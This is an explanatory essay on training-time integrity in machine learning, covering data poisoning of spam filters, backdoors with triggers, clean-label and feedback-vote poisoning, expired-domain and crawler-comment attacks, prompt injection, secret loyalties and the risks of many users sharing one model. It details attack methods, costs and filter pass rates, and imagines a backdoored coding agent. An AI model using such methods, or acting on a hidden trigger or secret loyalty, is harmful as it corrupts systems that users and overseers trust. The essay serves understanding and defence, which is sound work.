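# Why the integrity of machine-learning training matters as models spread across fields

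## What is training-time integrity, and how can it be lost?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models filter mail, flag malicious software, write computer code and answer questions. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds afterwards. Anyone who can change the examples, or the process that learns from them, can therefore change the model. *Training-time integrity* means that nobody has altered the training data, the training process or the resulting weights without authority, and that no error has corrupted them. Computer-security researchers have studied deliberate breaches since the mid-2000s. They call the main method *data poisoning*, which means adding, changing or removing training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

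Spam filters were among the earliest targets, and one of them, SpamBayes, is simple enough to show the whole mechanism. It learns from mail labelled as spam or legitimate. For every word, it calculates the share of spam messages that contain the word (*s*) and the share of legitimate messages that do (*h*), then scores the word *s*/(*s* + *h*). A score near 1 points to spam. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of its most telling words into a number between 0 and 1. It passes the message as legitimate if the number is at most 0.15, treats it as spam if the number is above 0.9, and otherwise marks it "unsure". Because spam changes all the time, an organisation may retrain its filter about once a week on the mail its users have received.

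In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied what an outsider could do to a spam filter just by sending it mail. Their attack messages were long lists of ordinary words. The messages were correctly labeled as spam in the training set, but retraining on them raised the spam score of every word they contained. For example, a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0, but adding 101 attack messages that contain it raises the score to about 0.66. When this happens to tens of thousands of words, the filter starts to mistake legitimate mail for spam. In the experiments, adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, an increase of about 1%, was enough that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. Nelson and colleagues point out that this percentage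 makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the messages were huge. About two hundred of them, filled from an English dictionary, contained seven times as many words as all the original mail together.

A second attack was less noticeable and targeted specific messages. For example, a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client could send the client spam containing the rivals' names and products. With 300 such messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. Neither attack involved breaking into a computer. The filter's owners trained it as planned, on real mail with correct labels.

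### How a model gets its behaviour

Most training follows a loop. The training program gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the right answer attached to that example (the *label*), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, developers usually run a *held-out test*, which measures the model on examples they kept out of its training.

Large language models go through the loop in several stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes them in order. The first and by far the largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, mostly from the public web. No person has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. One estimate the taxonomy cites is that the efficient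 amount of text for a model with 520 billion weights is 11 trillion fragments. The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, in this case good answers that people have written. Developers then often add a stage of human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

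Other companies often use the resulting model as a *base model* for their products, and they may fine-tune it again on their own data. Some operators also keep retraining their systems on whatever users send. All these stages change the same weights, so corruption at any stage can end up in the finished product.

This is hard to police because the behaviour is not written down anywhere. In conventional software, a malicious function consists of instructions that a reviewer can find by reading the right lines. In machine learning, a clean training program can still produce a compromised model. SpamBayes is relatively easy to check, since anyone can open its table of word scores and notice that an innocent word has a strange value. A language model has billions of weights, and they are not labelled by word. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights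 for hidden vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source software.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Information security has long had three goals, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, and a thief who copies a company's model weights violates it. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until the service stops violates it. Integrity means that the system remains authentic and uncorrupted. The paper's example of an integrity breach is a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. The goals can fail separately. A stolen model still works for its owner, and a model with a backdoor may stay online with its weights kept secret.

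Papers use the word "integrity" inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by their effect. They class poisoning that ruins a model for everyone as an availability attack, and poisoning that produces the particular outputs an attacker wants as an integrity attack. The attack that made SpamBayes useless is therefore an availability attack in their scheme. Training-time integrity refers to the cause instead. SpamBayes lost it because the attacker got misleading material into the training data, regardless of what the filter did afterwards.

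### Attacks that leave the weights alone

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), an early general classification of attacks on learning systems, draws a useful distinction between *causative* and *exploratory* attacks. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack probes or studies the finished system to find its errors, without affecting training. Several well-known attacks on today's AI systems are exploratory and so fall outside training-time integrity, although people often mention them together with attacks on training.

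Manipulated inputs are the oldest of them. Someone alters a stop sign so that a vision model mistakes it for a speed limit sign. The model's weights don't change, and it will read the next unaltered sign correctly.

*Prompt injection* is the counterpart for language models. An attacker places hostile instructions in something that a finished model reads while in use, such as a web page or an e-mail, again without changing the model's weights. For example, an e-mail might contain a line telling the user's AI assistant to forward private messages to a stranger. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

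False documents are the hardest to keep separate from poisoned training data. Many assistants look up material in a collection of documents before they answer, and an attacker who adds a false document to the collection can steer the answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that needs only one such document. They call this "knowledge base poisoning", an unfortunate name because the model has learned nothing from the document. A practical test is whether deletion fixes the problem. Deleting the false document stops the false answers, but deleting a poisoned example after training changes nothing, because its influence stays in the weights until someone trains the model again.

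Not every classification separates attacks on training from attacks on finished models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction in which harm travels between data and models, so it groups poisoning with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a finished model to ignore its restrictions. This grouping is useful for studying how data of any sort can misdirect a model. It is less useful for deciding what to protect, because a company can stop a jailbreak by changing what it lets users send, but cannot undo poisoning that way. Still, the distinction depends more on how data is used than on the data itself. The same hostile web page is a prompt injection when an assistant reads it and may become poison when a developer collects it for the next model.

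### The kinds of poisoning

Barreno and colleagues added two more distinctions to the one between causative and exploratory attacks. An attack may be *indiscriminate*, meant to cause errors of any kind, or *targeted* at a few chosen cases. It may also either let something harmful through (their narrow sense of "integrity") or cause so many errors that people stop using the system (their "availability"). In their running example, a program learns to detect intruders on a computer network, and someone who mis-trains it to ignore one particular break-in has carried out a causative, targeted integrity attack. They also saw early on that an attacker can shift a continuously learning system by small steps, which may be difficult to notice. *The security of machine learning* (2010) derived at least eight classes of attack from the three distinctions. The vocabulary has aged, but later taxonomies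 still rest on the same questions about what the attacker can influence, what effect they want and on how many cases.

In current terms, poisoning can degrade a model in general, as the dictionary messages did to SpamBayes, cause errors only on chosen cases, as with the rival bids, or plant a backdoor. The first published backdoors of this type date from 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and assigned any image with the patch to it.

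Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared general degradation with a backdoor. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. With clean data, logistic regression, a standard method, read 90.05% of the test digits correctly. They then corrupted 5% of the training examples (the *poisoning rate*). When they gave that 5% random wrong labels, accuracy fell to 87.65%. When they instead put a white square, three pixels wide, in the corner of those images and labelled them all "0", accuracy on normal digits was 90.10%, but the model read 98.6% of the other digits as zeros whenever the square was present. We can infer little from tiny images and old-fashioned classifiers about how easily the same attacks would work on a modern language model. The results do show why the two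 kinds of damage need separate names, since only general degradation lowered the score that developers normally look at.

A backdoor attack requires someone to corrupt the training and then someone to present the trigger to the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is the only attack on predictive models that needs control over both training and the finished model's inputs.

Attacks of all these kinds also differ in whether the attacker can alter the labels. An attacker who can has an easier job. Google's Gmail filter takes account of users' reports that a message is not spam, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported spam as "not spam" in massive numbers to change what the filter classifies as spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers can also use data with correct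 labels, which researchers call *clean-label* poisoning. The SpamBayes messages are one example. Another is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus products attach the labels. Planting a backdoor this way typically takes more examples, but clean-label poisoning defeats the most natural check, which is to have someone look through the data for wrong labels.

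Finally, an attacker may not need the training data. Someone with access to the weights can modify them directly, and a supplier can offer a base model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues call this *model poisoning*, and mention a variant in which the attacker interferes only with the random numbers that the training program uses. A company could check every training example and still miss such an attack, so training-time integrity has to cover the process and the weights as well as the data.

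### Three hard cases

The definition sounds tidy. It gets less so when one tries it on cases that its wording does not obviously settle.

Authentic data can be false, and the integrity of training data depends partly on why the data were published, not only on their content. Suppose a developer gathers medical pages from the web, and one of them gives a wrong dose because its author made a mistake. The developer's copy is exact, but the model may still learn the wrong dose. It seems best to call this a fault in the quality of the source rather than a loss of integrity, since the developer set out to collect what authors publish and did so. If someone instead posts the same page so that developers will collect it and their models will repeat the error, that is data poisoning. The two files may be identical, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference is why someone posted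 the page, and the only evidence of that is likely to be in the data's *provenance*, the record of where the data came from and what people did to them.

Random labelling errors raise the opposite problem, damage without an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which hardly covers an annotator's accidental errors, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave flaws without an adversary out of their taxonomy. Security specialists have good reason to exclude such flaws, because an adversary adapts to defences and a careless annotator doesn't. But the same wrong labels would reduce accuracy equally whether they were deliberate or accidental. For their random-label attack, Khan and Abusaqer picked images at random and gave each a random wrong label, which is more or less what careless labelling would produce. A definition that concerns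 the condition of the model should therefore include accidental corruption, even if preventing it calls for different measures.

A developer may also build in a bias and tell no one. For example, a company might train its assistant to favour the company's own products or to serve its owner's interests. A trained tendency to serve a particular person or organisation without users' knowledge is called a *secret loyalty*. If an employee created it behind the company's back, integrity is clearly lost. If the company's leadership ordered it, nobody acted without authority, and on a strict reading the model is exactly what its maker intended. Banerjee and Aarne's wording, "secret or unauthorized", would cover this case because the bias is secret. Their wording has some merit, since users suffer the same harm either way and cannot tell from outside which of the two happened. But it merges two failures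 with different remedies. Access controls and tamper-proof records can stop a rogue employee, but not the leaders who control those safeguards. In their case, the remedy has to be disclosure, or inspection by someone outside the company.

On the narrower reading, a model with complete training-time integrity can still deceive its users. It can also be inaccurate, unfair or easy to fool with a doctored stop sign. According to Vassilev and colleagues, trustworthiness depends on all of a system's attributes, and some of these conflict. For example, a model that developers tune for accuracy alone tends to do worse on fairness and resistance to attack.

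Integrity is still necessary for trust, even though some breaches do little damage. In the digit experiment, one classifier, a random forest, lost barely half a percentage point of accuracy when 5% of its labels were wrong. But people trust a model because they know what data it learned from, what its developers intended, and how it scored in tests. If someone unknown has altered the training, the known data and intentions no longer describe the model in use, and the test score may be worth little by itself, as the digit classifier with the white square shows. Users would then have no good reason to expect the model to behave well, even if it did so for years.

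## Why does wider adoption make tampering with training more dangerous?

If someone corrupts a model that one office uses, one office has a problem. The argument that wide adoption raises the stakes has five premises:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training data and training process, so changing these changes the model.
2. People outside the developer's company can get material into the data.
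3. A small amount of corrupted material can be enough.
4. The tests that developers run before release can miss the damage.
5. Many consequential uses rest on the same few models.

If all five hold, someone with modest means could cause errors in many places at once, and tracing them to their source might take a long time.

The first premise just describes machine learning. The second is true of only some data. Anyone can post a web page that a developer may collect, but normally only insiders can reach a bank's customer records. Laboratory results support the third premise. In some experiments, researchers planted backdoors in language models with about 250 documents. Laboratory results also support the fourth premise, since a backdoor can leave ordinary test scores unchanged, as the white-square backdoor did in the digit experiment.

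These four premises would be equally true of a model with ten users or ten million. The fifth premise is about adoption, and it has the least direct evidence. Adoption also affects the second premise over time, because later models learn from data produced by systems in use. It also changes what an attacker stands to gain.

### How many people and organisations use AI

Doctors have adopted AI quickly, though mostly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US doctors in January and early February. Of those who answered the question, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The Association's higher figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research and standards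 of care, at 39%. Fewer than one in five used AI to help with diagnosis. A corrupted summary could still mislead a doctor about a treatment, but the doctor would have a chance to catch the error.

For finance, the main source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. It found 86% adoption, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, up from 75% in the previous edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). These figures come from regulated firms reporting on themselves, about 100 of which completed the whole questionnaire, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A UK government survey from early 2025, cited in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of firms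 in finance and real estate had adopted AI, and 16% of firms across the economy. Larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted it.

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, which the White House budget office completed in April 2026. About half (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total grew by 105% in a year according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), or by 69% according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which uses a different baseline and attributes part of the growth to clearer reporting rules. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious effects. The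 inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where tampering might matter most. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

Figures for AI use in software go out of date fastest. Banerjee and Aarne write that AI generates 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, based on statements by the heads of Microsoft and Google. That figure is almost certainly too low now. They also mention Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code and reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. He is not a typical programmer, but his example shows how far the practice had already gone in some places.

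The doctors' survey gives indirect evidence of how widely the public uses AI. Thirty per cent of the doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, although only 8% said that most patients told them so. About 77% of the doctors used an AI system at least once a week outside work. The 30% figure is based on doctors' guesses about their patients, and the 77% figure comes from an unusually educated group, so neither should replace a proper count.

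### Many users, but how many models?

High adoption supports the fifth premise only to the extent that users rely on shared models or data. If every hospital and bank trained its own model on its own data, corruption in one model would not spread to the others.

Outside suppliers provide a growing share of the AI systems used in UK finance. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that they provided 39% of all the systems in the Bank of England's survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. In the US government, Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which agencies gave details. One reason is that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems,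 as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out.

Organizations that use outside suppliers don't necessarily share the same one. In the federal inventory, the most frequently named product, Microsoft's Copilot, appears in 102 of the 3,611 entries, or less than 3%. This may understate its reach, since one entry could cover a whole department and another a single team, but it still suggests more variety than the premise assumes. 凤凰网 reports that three suppliers account for 79% of UK financial firms' cloud and computing relationships, but renting computers from the same company is different from using the same model weights. If a cloud provider fails, its customers lose availability together, but their models may keep their integrity. The argument needs a count of how many important systems descend from each base model, whereas the figures for finance and government are counts of tools and suppliers.

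Suppose ten hospitals use machine-learning models to read scans. If each hospital has its own model, each model has a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. If all ten share one model, that model also has a 1% chance per year.

| In one year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals affected | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 9.6% | 1% |
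| Chance that all ten are affected | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Sharing one model leaves the expected damage the same and makes a year with any failure less likely. The last row gives the chance that all ten fail, which is 0.01 with a shared model. With independent models, it is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero.

Sharing a model is therefore worse only if ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. For hospitals they probably would, because when a single hospital's model goes wrong, a patient can get a second opinion elsewhere, and someone may notice that the hospital finds fewer tumours than its neighbours. If all ten hospitals make the same mistake, a second opinion repeats it and comparing hospitals doesn't reveal it. If harm grew with the square of the number of hospitals affected, for example, the expected harm would be about nine times greater with the shared model.

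The table's figure of 10⁻²⁰ is doubtful because it assumes that the ten models have nothing in common, and even different developers often start from the same public datasets. If a tenth of each model's risk came from one dataset that all ten had used, the chance of all ten failing together would be about 0.1% per year, only ten times lower than for a single model.

Research on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or shared components, supports this, though it concerns ordinary errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether shared components cause the same people to receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Hospitals that fine-tune the same base model may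 therefore fall between the two columns of the table, and closer to the second if an attacker has designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when its members all adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. Roughly, when employers judge applicants independently, one may notice a good applicant whom another overlooked, but employers who share an algorithm all overlook the same applicant.

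Raghavan has since co-written a thorough defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject the common complaint that a shared hiring algorithm locks more people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms employers use. Even when employers share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best candidate left for the second. They accept that a diverse set of algorithms gathers more information than a single one of similar quality, but note that a single system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well, if combining them is practical.

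Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing for hiring, but it doesn't apply to most of the cases that worry security researchers. The number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so when a model misses a tumour at one hospital, no patient at another gains a correct reading as a result. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their result changes if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they set this case aside because it would mean that diversity creates extra jobs. Medical screening, fraud detection and malware detection normally use a fixed threshold. Their objections to monoculture also don't include sabotage, which lets an opponent choose the shared system's failures.

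*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) refers to earlier findings that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that give different predictions in individual cases. For such tasks, organisations could use different models without accepting worse ones.

### What an attacker gains

The table assumes a 1% chance of corruption in both cases. If someone is deliberately attacking, the chance is probably higher for a model used by ten hospitals than for a model used by one, because the widely used model is a more valuable target.

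Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers have spent years and billions of dollars finding and planting flaws in individual programs. Each program takes separate work, and its owners often repair the flaw. But by 2028 a handful of coding *agents* (models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools such as a code editor) write nearly all new American software, so corrupting one agent is enough to put flaws into programs across the economy. Banerjee and Aarne expect the same incentive wherever governments rely on AI, and suggest that North Korea would have strong reasons to plant a backdoor in agents that the US government used for its paperwork.

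Suppose an attack costs *c* and has probability *p* of working, and that compromising each of the *N* organisations using the model is worth *v* to the attacker. The attacker's expected profit is *pNv* − *c*. The cost hardly depends on *N*, because the attacker corrupts the model once, however many organisations install it. The attack therefore becomes profitable when *N* exceeds *c*/(*pv*). If it costs $200,000, has a 10% chance of success and brings in $1,000 per organisation, it loses money on average when fewer than 2,000 organisations use the model. At 20,000 organisations, the expected profit is $1.8 million, even though the model is no less secure.

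These figures are invented, and the formula fits criminals better than spies. A state that wants to get into one particular ministry gains little from thousands of other victims, but wider adoption still helps it by making the ministry more likely to use the model.

If the extra attention from attackers tripled the shared hospital model's yearly risk to 3%, the expected number of affected hospitals would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and sharing would be worse on average as well as in the worst case. How strongly attackers respond to adoption is unknown, and there are too few confirmed attacks to estimate it reliably.

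Wider adoption also gives attackers new ways to tamper with training. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving AI scribes, programs that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. The note goes into the patient's record, and a hospital group may later train other models on its records or retrain the scribe on its own notes. People who posed as patients and gave false histories could therefore influence several later models without breaking into any computer system. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that such a campaign would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, but they know of no precedent and rate their confidence in the scenario as low. The cost estimate is less certain than the general point that training on scribes' notes can spread the effects of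 a false history beyond the doctor who hears it and perhaps a few colleagues.

The same loop exists wherever models learn from other models' output. Banerjee notes in a separate essay that a compromised model could produce training data that passes its fault to later generations. He also imagines many agents, built on one base model, exchanging messages. If the base model had a backdoor, one agent could pass the trigger to the next in ordinary communication. This is a quick, untested idea, but it illustrates a risk that separate users of a shared model would not face.

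Finally, as adoption widens, more people depend on data and models that they didn't make and don't understand well. In the UK survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems their firms had built, but only 24% said this of systems from outside. For outside systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Abtahi and colleagues project that one poisoned medical base model could reach 50 to 200 institutions. They compare this to the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders altered the company's updates and thousands of customers installed the intruders' code. The projection is meant for planning defences, and no such medical incident is on record.

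Financial regulators already worry about this kind of dependence. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, examined institutions' reliance on a few AI suppliers. It was concerned about how critical the services are, how concentrated the market is, and whether customers could switch to a substitute. A bank that learns its model is corrupt needs a substitute, and one built on the same base model would not help.

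### Does scale also help the defenders?

Fixed costs help the developer as well as the attacker. A developer has to protect its training process only once, however many customers it has, so having more customers gives it more money for defence and lowers the cost to each. A company with a million paying users can employ security staff that no single hospital could afford.

Developers that can afford to protect the integrity of training may still choose not to. Banerjee and Aarne observe that developers already work hard to prevent outages, which immediately lose revenue and annoy customers. They think reputation gives companies some reason to protect integrity too, but that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment. This seems right, because customers notice an outage within minutes but may never learn of a backdoor. A developer also bears only part of the loss when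 a hospital or a bank acts on a corrupted output. Large customers could correct this by demanding evidence of integrity, but many don't. Brookings found that more than 85% of the US government's high-impact AI uses in operation lacked some of the required information on risk measures.

People should also discover a corrupted model sooner when more of them use it. Suppose that each time the model misbehaves, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone recognises the problem. On average, it will misbehave 1,000 times before anyone finds out, however many people use it. That takes about 100 days if it misbehaves 10 times a day, and about one day if it misbehaves 1,000 times a day. On these assumptions, wider use doesn't increase the damage done before discovery.

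Wider adoption does increase the damage done after the fault is first recognised. If the developer needs a week to confirm the fault and withdraw the model, the little-used model misbehaves another 70 times and the popular one another 7,000. The assumption of a constant chance of recognition may also be too generous. A backdoor that causes occasional missed tumours produces cases that look like ordinary mistakes, and each hospital sees only a few of them, so someone would have to combine records from many hospitals to see the pattern. Once investigators suspect a shared model, however, they have only that model to examine and replace. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting, and the same should apply to some kinds of corruption.

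Banerjee raises a related doubt about the fictional attack in his own paper with Aarne. A backdoor that activates in all American software would activate so often that the developer would quite plausibly find it before release. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only programs that contain the phrase, so the harm doesn't simply grow with the number of users. He makes an exception for an attacker who already has some access to a few valuable targets and can place the phrase there. That attacker needs only a narrow backdoor, and the model's popularity matters mainly because the targets use it. Attackers who poison public data also can't control whether their material survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect.

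Sharing one careful developer's model can make each user safer while making it more likely that all of them fail together. Suppose ten hospitals that train their own models each face an independent 5% yearly chance of corruption, because they lack security staff, while a specialist developer could reduce the chance to 0.5%. If the hospitals share the developer's model, each hospital and its patients are ten times safer, and the expected number of affected hospitals falls from 0.5 to 0.05 a year. But the chance that all ten fail together rises from about 10⁻¹³ to 0.5%. A hospital manager would be right to choose the shared model, but a health ministry responsible for all ten has reason to hesitate, or at least to insist that some hospitals keep an independent model for comparison and as a fallback.

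The advantage also depends on how much of the training the developer can guard. Good locks and careful hiring protect the developer's own computers, but not the web pages that strangers publish and the developer later collects.

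## Who can change what a model learns?

Many people handle training data before a developer uses it, and the later stages of training involve still more. The table shows the route from the original source to the finished model.

| Point of access | Who can change what the model learns there | Main limit on them |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and code | Anyone who can publish or comment | The developer decides what to collect and keep |
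| Web addresses listed in a dataset | Whoever owns the address now | Checks that the content is still the same |
| Live traffic and user feedback | Any user | Filtering, and the number of other users |
| Labels from paid workers | The workers and the firms that manage them | Qualification tests and comparison with other workers |
| Joint training | Each hospital or device that takes part | Admission rules, and averaging with the others |
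| Shared datasets and base models | Whoever publishes them | Developers have to choose to download them |
| The developer's own systems | Staff, AI agents, and intruders with stolen passwords | Permissions and review |

### Web pages, comments and code

Developers of language models usually start with pages saved by a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, gives away billions of these copies, and many training datasets come from it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who runs a website controls only what the site serves. Whoever builds the dataset decides which pages to collect, what text to extract and how much of it to keep.

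That selection is an attacker's main practical obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often comments left on other people's websites would get through it. Working with saved pages from Common Crawl rather than live sites, they replaced the existing comments with test text and ran the pages through the processing steps behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Out of every 100,000 pages, about 3,400 had comments. The program that strips out menus and other clutter kept the planted comment on about 2,440 of them. Rules about length, repetition and similar features reduced these to about 700, a check for English to 280, and a quality score to 134. An attempt on a random page therefore had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data.

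When the pages kept their original comments, 7.2% of them passed the filters, compared with 5.5% when the comments were planted. Nearly all the loss came from ordinary selection, which discards most of the web, rather than from detection of the poison, and an attacker can compensate by planting comments on more pages. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, as some laboratory experiments suggest, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many. They may overestimate the attacker's chances, since a saved page doesn't show whether the site blocks bots or has a moderator, and the large AI companies may filter differently. Advertisements also put strangers' text on other people's pages, but they were useless for poisoning because a browser loads them after the page itself, so a crawler that saves only the original page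 never records them.

Some opponents of AI are already trying to get bad data into training. They run services that feed crawlers faulty text and code, or trap them in mazes of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues checked eight such sites and found 564 different documents from three of them in Common Crawl in the first half of 2026. The other five had left nothing, for mundane reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or loading text in the browser. A single page from one of the mazes had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. Propagandists have had more success by publishing in large quantities. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted roughly 40,000 English-language items from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Their presence in the archive doesn't prove that any developer trained on them.

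Strangers can also add code to training data, because anyone can create a public repository on a site such as GitHub. Zhang and colleagues took code from one of the poisoning services and ran it through the published filters of StarCoder2, a dataset and model for programming. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, about the same as the 95.0% they accepted of ordinary code, although two thirds of the samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors. Faulty code usually looks like normal code, which is what the filters check for.

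Website owners can also block crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. This may not help integrity, because publishers who value their work have a reason to block crawlers, while propagandists want them to visit. Blocking could therefore raise the share of doubtful material among the pages crawlers can still collect.

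### Addresses that change hands

Publishers of large image datasets often release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, because the files would be too big or too legally risky to publish. Each developer who wants the dataset then downloads the images from those addresses. By then, some website owners may have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone who has since bought those names can put any image at the old addresses.

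Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, for about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the some 400 million images it lists. The researchers bought a few names for each of ten datasets, served no images, and counted the requests that arrived. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The attacker can't change the captions, but in a test on a private copy, replacing 1,000 images still made a model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

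The $60 price is best treated as historical, because six datasets have since added *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from each image, and the most popular download program can now reject an image whose hash has changed. LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, went offline after Stanford researchers found thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in it, and returned in a cleaned version, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. But the weakness hasn't disappeared, since three big datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards usable images, because it rejects harmless changes such as resizing. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

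Wikipedia has a related problem. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which are taken on a predictable schedule and preserve whatever an article contained at that moment. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edits that well-timed changes could have survived in 6.5% of English articles, and in a median of 8.2% across other languages. They expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates. They suggest taking the snapshot in random order, or holding it back for a day or so while editors make corrections.

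### Users and hired labellers

Some systems learn from the people who use them, as SpamBayes did from incoming mail. *WAPP* (2026) describes a web application firewall, which checks what visitors type into a website before the site processes it. The firewall learns from live traffic what normal input looks like in each field and blocks anything else. In a test on the username field of a practice website, rules learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.2% of the training requests were malicious, the rules let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% they let through half, and at 1% all of them. The website's owner would have had no warning, since the rules still accepted every legitimate username in the test. The malicious requests first had to get past an existing firewall, because the system doesn't learn from requests that firewall blocks.

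The obvious defence is to trust only patterns that come from many visitors over a long enough time. On a separate set of simulated traffic, such filters raised a score for resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. Applied to the username field, they stopped all the attacks even when 10% of the traffic was malicious, but they also rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. By default, the system allowed a special character only if at least 90% of earlier entries contained it, a rule that blocks attackers but also blocks people with a hyphen in their name.

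Chatbot users influence training less directly. Many chatbots let people vote answers up or down, and some developers use the votes in later training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with no special access could exploit this. The user writes prompts that make the model likely to produce a false statement, then votes for the answers that contain it. After training on a few hundred such votes, two small models (7 billion weights each) repeated invented facts in other conversations, and their general test scores barely changed. However, in one experiment, about invented creatures, the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples. A single user of a popular chatbot would supply a far smaller share, and the developer may discard suspicious votes or not train on votes at all.

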